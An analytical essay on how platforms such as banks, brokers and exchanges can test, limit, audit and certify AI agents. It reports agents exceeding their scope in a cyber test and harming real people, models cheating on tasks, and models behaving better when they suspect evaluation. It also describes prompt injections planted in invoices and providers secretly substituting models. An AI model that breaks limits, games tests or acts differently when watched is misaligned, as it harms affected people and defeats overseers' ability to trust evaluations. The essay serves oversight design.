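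Alignment covers both loyalty to the principal and respect for limits that protect others, and a platform can judge the second much better than the first. It can fairly test whether an agent uses other people's passwords, lies to sellers or floods a website with requests, because these actions harm other people. But the platform is often the other party to the principal's deal, so it has a motive to test loyalty badly.

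When a platform proposes a rule, it helps to ask who loses if an agent breaks it. The mill loses if the agent logs in to its system, while the shop loses some income if the agent skips the advertisements. Advertising may pay for the shop's website, and perhaps the shop can set commercial terms for using it, but it should then call the rule a commercial term and not tell the owner that the agent is misaligned.

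An agent that invents a rival offer to get a discount is loyal to its owner but dishonest to the seller, so it breaks a limit that protects others. A spending cap mostly protects the owner, but a bank can still fairly test whether an agent obeys it, because the owner set the cap and the bank only has to compare it with the payment.

Owners who judge an agent's loyalty alone may also miss problems that a platform could detect. One owner may never notice that an agent sends every payment through a service that pays the agent's provider a fee, but a bank could see the pattern across a thousand accounts. I think the bank should tell the owners what it has seen and let them decide whether to keep the agent.

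### What a platform can test from outside

A platform can't observe an agent's aims, but it can give the agent an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. To test whether an agent stays within its authority, a bank could set a limit of $5,000 per payment and then present an invoice for $5,600. A good agent would ask the owner, while a bad one might split the bill into two payments of $2,800. The bank should also include invoices that the agent may pay, since otherwise an agent that refused everything would get full marks.

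In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

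Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulated copies to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A platform therefore can't test whether an agent respects limits by asking it what they are. However, a hacking exercise invites aggressive behaviour, so 9 in 43 isn't an estimate of how often an agent would break into the mill's system while paying a bill.

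The bank can best test whether an agent resists planted instructions by using pairs of cases. It gives the agent the same email twice, once as the mill wrote it and once with a hidden line telling the agent to pay a different account. The bank then counts how often the agent obeys the hidden line and how often it still pays the genuine invoice. The second count matters because if an agent stops work whenever it sees odd text, anyone could block a payment by adding a strange sentence. The bank should also put the hidden line in attachments and web pages, since an agent that ignores it in an email may obey it there.

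This kind of test has to be more hostile than a test of competence. A bank can use a varied sample of ordinary invoices to estimate how often an agent misreads them, but a thief tries many wordings until one works and then sends that one to everybody. The experiments in Microsoft's simulated market, where hidden instructions redirected some agents' payments, used attacks written in advance. A bank that did the same would measure resistance only to attacks that were already known. A more informative test would have people or other models rewrite the attack after each failure, and would report how many attempts they needed.

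Even here the platform's interests can affect the test. A shop has strong reason to test agents against instructions planted by dishonest sellers, but less reason to test them against its own banners saying that only two mixers are left.

A tester can check whether an agent is honest with counterparties by giving it facts and comparing its statements with those facts. For example, the tester tells the agent that its owner will pay up to $400 and has no other offers, then plays a seller who asks about both. The agent may refuse to reveal the owner's top price, but it shouldn't invent a rival offer. A more basic test is whether the agent admits to being an AI. In June 2026 AISI introduced RealityTest, a benchmark for this that covers five languages in text and speech.

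### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the agent behaving as it would elsewhere, but recent models often recognise when they are being evaluated. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently as a result. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect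 is, or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

Other experiments have found effects in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

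*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The models ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles while working on long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what was being tested. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the evaluation changed its results substantially, in opposite directions.

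These findings are compatible if what matters is the model's guess about the purpose of the test. The line that peralice added mentioned a benchmark and described it as measuring behaviour.

For a bank, this makes a pass mark hard to interpret. Suppose an agent breaks a rule at rate *a* when it recognises a case as a test of that rule, and at rate *b* when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *t* of the test cases, the bank measures

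t · a + (1 − t) · b

By peralice's figures, an agent breaks the rule 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose the bank admits agents that break the rule in at most 10% of test cases. An agent that recognised half the cases as tests would score 20.5% and fail. If it recognised nine in ten, it would score 9.7% and pass, although it would still break the rule 34% of the time when it didn't suspect a test.

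Running more cases doesn't solve this, because the 3,000 clean results would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only for situations that the agent treats the same way as the test. The bank also can't solve it by making the pass mark stricter for every agent, because some may behave better in real use than in the test, as OpenAI's models did.

A failed alignment test is still useful evidence for the bank. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. This seems right to me, since an agent that attacks people because it wrongly believes they are simulated is dangerous to real people. So a bank can be more confident in excluding an agent that fails an alignment test than in vouching for one that passes.

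More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. The simulation was realistic enough that the models did little better than chance at telling it from real use. Those models are now old, and newer ones may notice details they missed.

A bank can test an agent more realistically than a laboratory can because it already runs the real system. It could connect the agent to a willing customer's account for a month and hold every payment until the customer approved it. The invoices, emails and suppliers would all be real, so the agent would have few clues that it was being tested. But a month of one customer's invoices might contain no forgeries or planted instructions, so the bank would still need artificial cases to test for rare dangers.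 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each.

### Changes after the test

Even a perfect test describes only the version of the agent that was tested. The provider can later switch to a cheaper model, edit the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), or add a tool. A new sentence in the prompt such as "pay overdue bills at once" might lead the agent to skip its check on new account numbers. An agent that gains a web browser will encounter instructions planted on web pages, which the tested version never read.

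The signature on a request doesn't reveal any of these changes. Developers often publish a model card, a document describing how they trained and tested a model, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card contains no cryptographic proof that the deployed model matches the description.

Model substitution means running a different model from the one advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can save money by using a smaller model, or a quantised one, which stores its numbers less precisely and so needs less memory. A company may also send requests to another model when its servers are busy, without meaning to cheat anyone.

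An agent provider can itself be deceived if it buys access to a model from a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. It found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. It then checked 24 endpoints, each sold as a particular model, at three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

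These were unofficial sellers, and individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. The results show how large the difference can be when someone substitutes a model, but not how often established agent providers do so.

### Auditing the answers

An auditor who can't look inside a service can send it questions and study the replies. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues found that models gave at most their family name and developer, and that a hidden instruction could often make one model claim to be another. A program trained to recognise models by their writing style did no better than chance at distinguishing full models from quantised ones. A test that compared batches of replies also did no better than chance when a quantised model wrote a fifth of them.

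A dishonest provider can also recognise the auditor's questions, whether or not the model does. If the questions come from a public benchmark, the provider can send them to the genuine model and send everyone else's questions to the cheaper one.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a better audit for services that substitute only some of their replies. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and proceeds as follows:

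1. Send the service 200 ordinary requests and collect the replies.
2. Have the copy calculate how improbable the words of each reply are. The score, z, is the reply's total surprise minus the surprise expected from the genuine model, divided by the standard deviation.
3. Recalculate the scores at different temperatures, the setting that controls a model's randomness, and keep the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This stops the auditor from accusing an honest service that merely uses an unusual setting.
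4. Count the replies with z above 3. Too many suggest that another model wrote some of them. In one set-up, the auditor flags the service if there are more than seven.

The table gives the chance of catching a service that sells the open model Qwen3.8-27B but uses a substitute for 10% of its replies. The replies are longer ones, produced with each service's default settings.

| Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
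|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by an outside host | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0% | 0% |

An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes up to eight minutes on a graphics processor. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. The audit is usually effective, but it almost always misses one substitute, and in Mei and colleagues' results, sending more requests doesn't help detect it.

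The audit would also be difficult for a bank to use. The auditor needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret for their leading models. The auditor also needs the model's text, while the bank receives only an amount, an account number and a date. When a service added its own standing instructions, the audit flagged it in 79% of trials with short replies and 99% of trials with long ones. Nearly every agent has such instructions, so the auditor would have to know them and allow for them. The method is therefore better suited to an agent provider checking its supplier than to a bank checking the agent.

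### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation replaces this guesswork with technical evidence from the computer that runs the agent. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that protects the software inside from the machine's own operator. In outline, a bank could use one like this:

1. During the admission test, the bank records a digital fingerprint of the agent's model, instructions and software. Any edit changes the fingerprint.
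2. When the agent later wants to make a payment, the bank sends it a new random number.
3. The chip calculates the fingerprint of what is now running and signs it, together with the random number, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The bank checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, it treats the agent as untested.

The hardware slows the model down only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the first word took 79 milliseconds to appear instead of 68, and total output fell by about 3%. With a single request, output fell by 15%.

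However, the bank now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have extracted secret keys from this kind of hardware. The provider also has to cooperate, and the bank or someone it trusts has to be able to inspect the software that the fingerprint identifies.

A bigger difficulty is that many agent providers rent their model from another company, which runs it on its own computers. The provider can seal its own code but not the model, and a small provider can't make a large AI company change how it serves its models. Attestation also shows only that the agent hasn't changed, not that it was good to begin with.

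### Verifiable execution traces

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) designed a method for agents that run on a rented model. They worry that the host, the company running the agent, could change the agent's decisions or write them itself, and they cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their method produces a verifiable execution trace, which is a record of the agent's exchanges with its model and tools, with a proof for each exchange.

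For the bakery's payment, it could work like this:

1. The provider publishes an identity document. It names the model and tools, contains fingerprints of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and states how to verify each part. The agent's ID is a fingerprint of the whole document, so an edit produces a new ID.
2. When the agent consults its model, an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection. The host can't complete the connection without the notary, and the notary can't read what passes through it.
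3. The notary signs a sealed record of the exchange.
4. The host sends the payment instruction to the bank with this record, hiding passwords and other secrets.
5. The bank checks the notary's signature, checks that the request matches the identity document, and confirms that the model's reply contains this payment.

A faster alternative is to send the traffic through a proxy, an intermediary computer whose secure hardware signs the data passing through it. Because the proxy handles the text unencrypted, Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public information such as market prices.

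In the experiments, the proxy made calls up to about 20% slower. The notary added 16% to 77% to the time taken by the first message, depending on the model. By the 32nd message, calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as without the notary, because the agent sends the model the whole conversation each time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an unprotected call took 1.8 seconds, the first notarised message 2.5 seconds and the 32nd 6.6 seconds. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for an invoice due in a few days, but it would matter for high-speed trading.

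In principle, a mathematical proof that the model did its calculations correctly would remove the need for both the notary and special hardware. But such a proof took about 15 seconds for each output of a network with 61,000 parameters, and modern language models have billions.

The traces leave several gaps. The bank has to trust the notary, since anyone who stole the notary's signing key could forge records. It also has to trust the company that serves the model. A trace can reveal that an agent provider called a different service, but not that the company secretly swapped the model and kept the name, because the notary would still accurately record the wrong model's answers.

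The method also doesn't prove that a record is new. A host could submit April's proof again in May to pay the mill twice, unless the bank kept a list of proofs it had already accepted. The host can also choose which outputs to show. Suppose an agent resists a planted instruction 90% of the time. If a dishonest host ran it ten times, there would be a 65% chance that the agent followed the instruction at least once, and the host could send the bank only that run. The bank would then pay the thief on the basis of a genuine record.

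### When to test again

If a bank can detect changes to an agent through attestation or identity documents, it can require a new test after each change. Otherwise it has to rely on the provider to report changes, or test on a schedule.

Testing every change gives the bank the most current evidence, but it's expensive for an agent that changes often. At the earlier price of ten cents a case, a 30,000-case test costs $3,000, so an agent edited every week would need $156,000 of testing a year, compared with $12,000 if it were tested each quarter. The rule could also make agents less safe. If a test takes several days, a provider that finds a security hole has to wait to release the fix, and it may put off small improvements.

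Testing on a schedule is cheaper and doesn't require the bank to notice changes. But if a provider makes a harmful change at a random time during the quarter, the bank will take six and a half weeks on average to test the new version, and could take 13. A provider that knows the test date can also restore the old version for the day, though unannounced dates would make this harder. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about resellers, that passing their checks in one period doesn't show that a service will use the same model later.

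Testing an agent only after someone changes it would also miss some problems. An agent with a memory can start to behave differently as it collects information, even if nobody edits it. Thieves also invent new instructions to plant, so an unchanged agent that resisted every earlier attack may fall for a new one.

I would therefore combine the two and match the test to the size of the change. Suppose a provider changes its model or adds a tool twice a year and makes 50 small edits to its instructions. The bank could run the full test for the two large changes, 1,000 cases for each small edit, and four unannounced tests of 3,000 cases each with new attacks. This would cost $12,200 a year, about the same as four scheduled full tests. The 1,000-case tests would catch an edit that made the agent obey planted instructions one time in 100, but probably not one that made it obey them one time in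 10,000.

While a changed agent waits for a new test, the bank could still let it prepare payments for the owner to approve. The provider could then release an urgent repair the same day.

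## Limits on each action, and how exchanges use them

A platform can also limit an agent's actions, such as with spending caps and holds, without examining the agent itself. A bank that does this doesn't need test cases, and its limits work the same way even if the provider changed the model last night. The limits also restrain a thief who has the owner's password. But the bank can apply rules only to the payment instruction and the account's history, because that is all it sees.

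### Six controls on one payment

Suppose the forged invoice fools the bakery's agent, and the agent asks the bank to send $4,200 to the thief's account. Six controls could apply to that request.

The bank first checks the request against the agent's permission scope, the list of things the agent may do. The list might include paying suppliers but not borrowing money. Above all, it should leave out anything that would let the agent loosen the other controls. An agent that can change the phone number the bank sends its questions to can approve its own payments. Paying a supplier is on the list, so the request passes this check.

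The bank then applies caps on size and rate. The owner's limit is $5,000 per payment, so the request passes again. A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total loss by itself, because an agent can send many payments before anyone notices. If s is the largest payment allowed, r is the number of payments allowed per hour, and t is the number of hours until somebody stops the agent, the most it can lose is

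s × r × t

An agent limited to $5,000 per payment and ten payments an hour could still lose $600,000 in 12 hours overnight with nobody watching. If the bank also capped total payments in any 24 hours at $15,000, the agent could lose no more than that in the night.

A plausibility check compares the request with what is normal for this account. The bakery has paid the mill 24 times, always between $3,900 and $4,500 and to the same account number. The new payment names the mill and is a normal size, but the account number is different. The bank can notice this without reading the invoice or knowing anything about the agent.

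Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a new account number doesn't prove fraud. The bank therefore holds the payment and asks the owner to confirm it. Holds are most useful for steps that are hard to reverse, such as a transfer to a stranger. The owner still has to check properly, for instance by phoning the mill on a number from an old invoice. The bank can help by explaining what is unusual and by asking rarely. If five of the bakery's 100 monthly invoices involve a new account, the owner can look into each one, but an owner who had to confirm all 100 would probably soon approve them without reading.

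Monitoring means looking for patterns across many payments. If the thief sends the same forged invoice to 24 bakeries, each owner sees only one, but the bank sees 24 customers paying the same new account in one week.

Finally, the bank can shut the agent off by cancelling its waiting payments and blocking new ones, but it has to know which requests came from the agent. If the agent logs in with the owner's password, the bank may have to lock out both. Under rules in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, a trading firm should likewise always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order, so that it can withdraw the right orders. Even a platform that judges only actions therefore needs some identity checks.

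### How European exchanges admit trading software

Exchanges have taken instructions from outsiders' software for much longer than banks have. In trading, an algorithm is a program that decides at least one feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing. Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

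EU law sets separate duties for exchanges and their members, the firms that trade on them. Exchanges follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), and members follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The regulation for exchanges was still in force in September 2026, although ESMA had proposed a new version in 2025 that would add requirements for circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move sharply.

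An exchange first examines the firm. Its membership conditions must cover, among other things, the qualifications of key staff. It reassesses members every year and can suspend or expel them.

The exchange then requires the member firm to put an algorithm through a conformance test before deploying or substantially updating it. The test checks whether the algorithm can place, change and cancel orders, and whether it copes when market data stop arriving. Like Visa's certification stage, the test doesn't assess the algorithm's judgement.

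An algorithm can pass this test and still contribute to disorderly trading, for instance by selling faster and faster into a falling market. The member must certify that it has tested the algorithm for this danger and explain how it did so. The exchange must offer a simulator or dummy securities for such tests, but members can test elsewhere. The exchange does not have to check whether the tests were adequate or review their results.

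So on competence, the exchange can take the member's word. It then controls what the algorithm does:

- It limits how many orders each member can send per second.
- It rejects orders that are outside a set price range or unusually large.
- It monitors orders in real time, and its alerts must appear within five seconds.
- It can halt trading automatically when prices become too volatile.
- It can suspend a member and cancel the member's unexecuted orders.

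Members have to apply similar limits before their orders reach the exchange. The European Commission also requires them to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Each algorithm has to be watched by the trader in charge of it and by a risk team that doesn't answer to that trader.

Some exchange members let clients send orders through the member's systems, which is the closest parallel to a bank that accepts a customer's agent. ESMA expects the member to put its own limits on those orders even if the client already has some, and only the member may change the settings. By the same logic, the bakery's bank shouldn't rely on a spending cap inside the agent, since a planted instruction might lead the agent to ignore it.

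Limits don't work well if firms set them badly. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms checked their orders. Most firms had controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA therefore issued a non-binding briefing on what regulators expect. Firms need "hard blocks" that a trader can't override, even by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader when an order comes close to a limit.

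ESMA also expects firms to check the combined size of an order's slices, because each slice can be within the limit even when the total exceeds it. A bank could similarly add up an agent's payments to each supplier over a week. This would catch an agent that split a bill in two to get around the owner's limit.

A bank would find other parts of this system harder to copy. An exchange can accept a member's declaration partly because the member is usually a regulated firm with a risk department, whereas a start-up that sells agents to bakeries may have neither a risk department nor a financial regulator. An exchange can also compare each order with the current market price, but a bank has no such price to compare an invoice with.

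### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

American regulators put these duties on brokers, the firms that connect customers to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to stop:

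- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders of the wrong price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply. The rule covers the broker's own trading and trades that customers direct themselves through the broker's connection.

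Knight Capital was an experienced broker that handled about 10% of all trading in American-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when it had filled a customer's order, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

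In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, so those began to run Power Peg as well.

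In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

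Several controls might have prevented this:

| Control | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|
| A size limit on each order | Probably not, since the trades averaged about 100 shares |
| Knight's cap on prices, 9.5% from the market price | No, since it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened |
| A second technician checking the installation | Yes, if they noticed the missed server |
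| Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Yes, soon after the first customer order was full |
| A total limit that automatically stopped new orders | Yes, within seconds |

Comparing the orders going in and out looks like the best of these, because it would have caught the excess orders whatever caused them. A second technician would have helped only with this kind of mistake.

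Knight's unwanted shares collected in an account with a total limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The screen that staff used to monitor positions didn't display account limits. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight would have lost about $140,000 on $2 million of shares if it had lost money at the same rate as on the full amount.

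The case raises problems for relying on identity checks alone and for admission tests. Everyone knew who Knight was, and it had plenty of money to lose and bore the $460 million loss itself, yet it didn't have a second person check the installation. An exchange that tested one server at random that morning would have had a seven in eight chance of choosing one that worked.

But Knight also shows that requiring limits isn't enough. The Market Access Rule had already applied for more than a year. Knight had reviewed its controls, but the review mostly confirmed that the existing ones worked and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

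### How brokers admit AI agents

Several brokers let agents in while the large banks were keeping them out. The American brokers Public and Robinhood opened to agents on 31 March and 27 May, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Scalable Capital, a German broker, has since done the same, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

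To use an AI agent to trade on Robinhood, a customer needs an account in good standing and an AI program that supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to outside services. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all support it. The customer enters Robinhood's web address in the program, logs in to authorise the agent, and opens a separate account for it. The steps in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* include no test of the agent. In the disclosures in *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders.

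Robinhood instead limits what an agent can do. An agent can trade only in its own account, so the customer decides how much money to put at risk. According to a guide by Finder, agents can't transfer or lend cryptocurrency or place options orders that combine several contracts. Robinhood asks the customer to approve each trade unless they turn this off. The customer can also disconnect an agent with one tap, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading for the retail market*. eWeek's *Robinhood Now Lets AI Agents Trade Stocks, Spend Money* describes a virtual credit card that Robinhood offers for shopping, with a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase.

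Brokers have been more willing than banks to admit agents, perhaps partly because a foolish trade usually leaves the customer with some shares, while a bank payment can leave the customer with nothing. A hijacked agent that can't make transfers also can't simply send the money to a thief.

In late September, Robinhood began offering its roughly 29 million customers ready-made agents that run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers had by then opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day. That is up to 200 a day per account, far more than anyone could approve by hand. Many of these transactions are probably requests for data, because Finder puts the total value of agents' trades at just over $1.6 billion, and 30 million trades of $54 each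 would exceed that in a day.

Robinhood lets customers set most of their agents' limits, including how much money the agent gets, how much it can trade at a time, and whether someone approves its trades. Coinbase also lets customers set their agents' limits. This makes sense when only the customer stands to lose. But customers have little reason to set limits that protect other traders, which is why ESMA wants firms to control the limits on their clients' orders.

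Regulators and politicians have begun to ask whether this is enough. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has warned that agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress wrote to the SEC to ask whether it had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes, and whether a broker has fewer duties when the customer uses an outside agent. Roberts reports that Robinhood sees an agent's suggestions and actions as like those a customer might get from the internet or a friend.

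### What limits miss

Limits are poor at catching many small errors. Suppose the bakery's agent keeps missing early-payment discounts that average $15 on each of 100 invoices a month. The bakery loses $18,000 a year, more than it would lose to four forged invoices from the mill, but none of the payments is large or unusual. The bank doesn't see the invoices, so it can't tell that a discount was missed. To catch the error, the owner would have to compare a sample of invoices with the payments now and then.

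An agent can also do harm by failing to act. If it misses the bakery's insurance payment, the bank has no request to check.

Agents can still do harm within the caps. An exchange that rejects prices more than 9.5% from the market would let an agent overpay for a share by 5%. The exchange could set a tighter range, but it would then reject more genuine orders whenever prices moved quickly. Limits on trading also don't restrict what an agent can read. Robinhood's agents can see the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's accounts there, so a hijacked agent could pass these on without placing an order.

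The hardest problem for limits is that agents may fail together. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers with agents, each agent can spend at most $5,000 a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day of wasting the whole amount. If the agents fail independently, about ten will fail on a typical day and hardly ever more than 25. If they all share a model and the same weakness, they might instead all fail on the same day:

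| | Independent failures | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss on a typical day | About $50,000 | $0 |
| Loss on the worst day | Rarely above $125,000 | $50 million |

The second bank would have a 69% chance of having no failures in its first year, and might then conclude that its limits were generous enough.

Agents that share a model will fall somewhere between these extremes, because their instructions and tools differ. But they share habits. In Microsoft's simulated market, some models took the first offer every time. In the demonstration Roberts saw, Robinhood's customers could choose among only three models, so a very large number of accounts could come to depend on each one.

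Agents can cause trouble in markets together even if none of them makes an obvious mistake. Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data will respond to the same signals with the same trades, making prices more volatile. This is still a prediction about AI agents. If 150,000 agents each sold $2,000 of one company's shares on the same morning, the orders would be small individually but total $300 million. A circuit breaker could pause trading in the shares, but only after the price had moved.

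A platform could also set a combined limit for all agents that use the same model. For example, once agents using one model had sent $500,000 to new accounts in a day, the bank could hold their further payments to such accounts. The EU and American limits described above apply to single orders, customers or firms, not to all orders from one model. Robinhood could set a combined limit for the agents it hosts, because it knows which model each customer chose. For outside agents, a platform would need the provider to disclose the model, and might need attestation to confirm it.

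A combined limit would also stop good actions. A thief could trigger it to delay thousands of genuine payments, and investors who relied on their agents might be unable to sell while prices were falling. The platform would therefore have to let customers keep acting for themselves while their agents waited.

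## When outsiders do the certifying

A platform can't learn which agents are good at their work by limiting what they do, and a small shop can't run 30,000 test cases to find out. It could rely on an outside certifier instead.

Outside certification could save a lot of money. Suppose 300 platforms each want to test the same 200 agents, at the earlier price of $3,000 for a full test. If each platform did its own testing, together they would pay for 60,000 tests, or $180 million. A certifier that tested each agent once would spend $600,000. If it made every test ten times as large, it would spend $6 million, still only a thirtieth of what the platforms would.

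A certifier may also learn more about an agent than a bank can. A provider might show its instructions and logs to one auditor who promised to keep them secret, but it would be unlikely to show them to 300 platforms, some of which offer agents of their own. A certifier also holds no deposits, so it has no reason to fail an agent for moving the bakery's idle cash to a better account. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025). Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies agents.

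The drawback is that a certifier that wrongly passes an agent puts the customers of all 300 platforms at risk, whereas a bank that wrongly admits one endangers only its own customers. AIUC gives a similar warning about its own industry in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. It warns that if everyone depends on a few certifiers or testing methods, everyone may be falsely confident at once.

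### Who checks the certifier

Platforms that rely on a certifier need some reason to trust it. The usual solution is accreditation, in which another body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. For ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI, accreditation bodies check the certifiers against a second standard, which iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes. For example, the certifier BSI holds accreditations from American, Dutch and British bodies, according to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

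BSI also audits companies for AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, but that scheme has a different structure:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | How a company manages AI | A particular agent and its set-up |
| Author of the standard | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Who accredits the auditors | Separate accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who audits policies and controls | The certifier | An accredited auditor |
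| Who tests the agent | Nobody | AIUC |
| Who issues the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |

AIUC-1 is much closer to what a platform needs, because a company can manage AI carefully and still sell an agent that pays forged invoices. But AIUC does most of the jobs itself, so there is less outside checking. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

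The two schemes also differ on advice. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditation body NABCB uses to assess certifiers, states that the ISO rules bar certifiers from giving a company advice specific to it. AIUC-1 isn't subject to those rules. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, explains that AIUC's staff help a provider fix gaps in its controls and then run the technical tests, while Schellman only audits. The help probably makes agents safer, but AIUC then has to judge fixes it recommended.

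A certificate also has to expire or be easy to cancel, because an agent's provider can replace the model overnight. AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, with technical tests every quarter. Certificates under the European Union's AI Act can last much longer, four or five years depending on the type of system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*.

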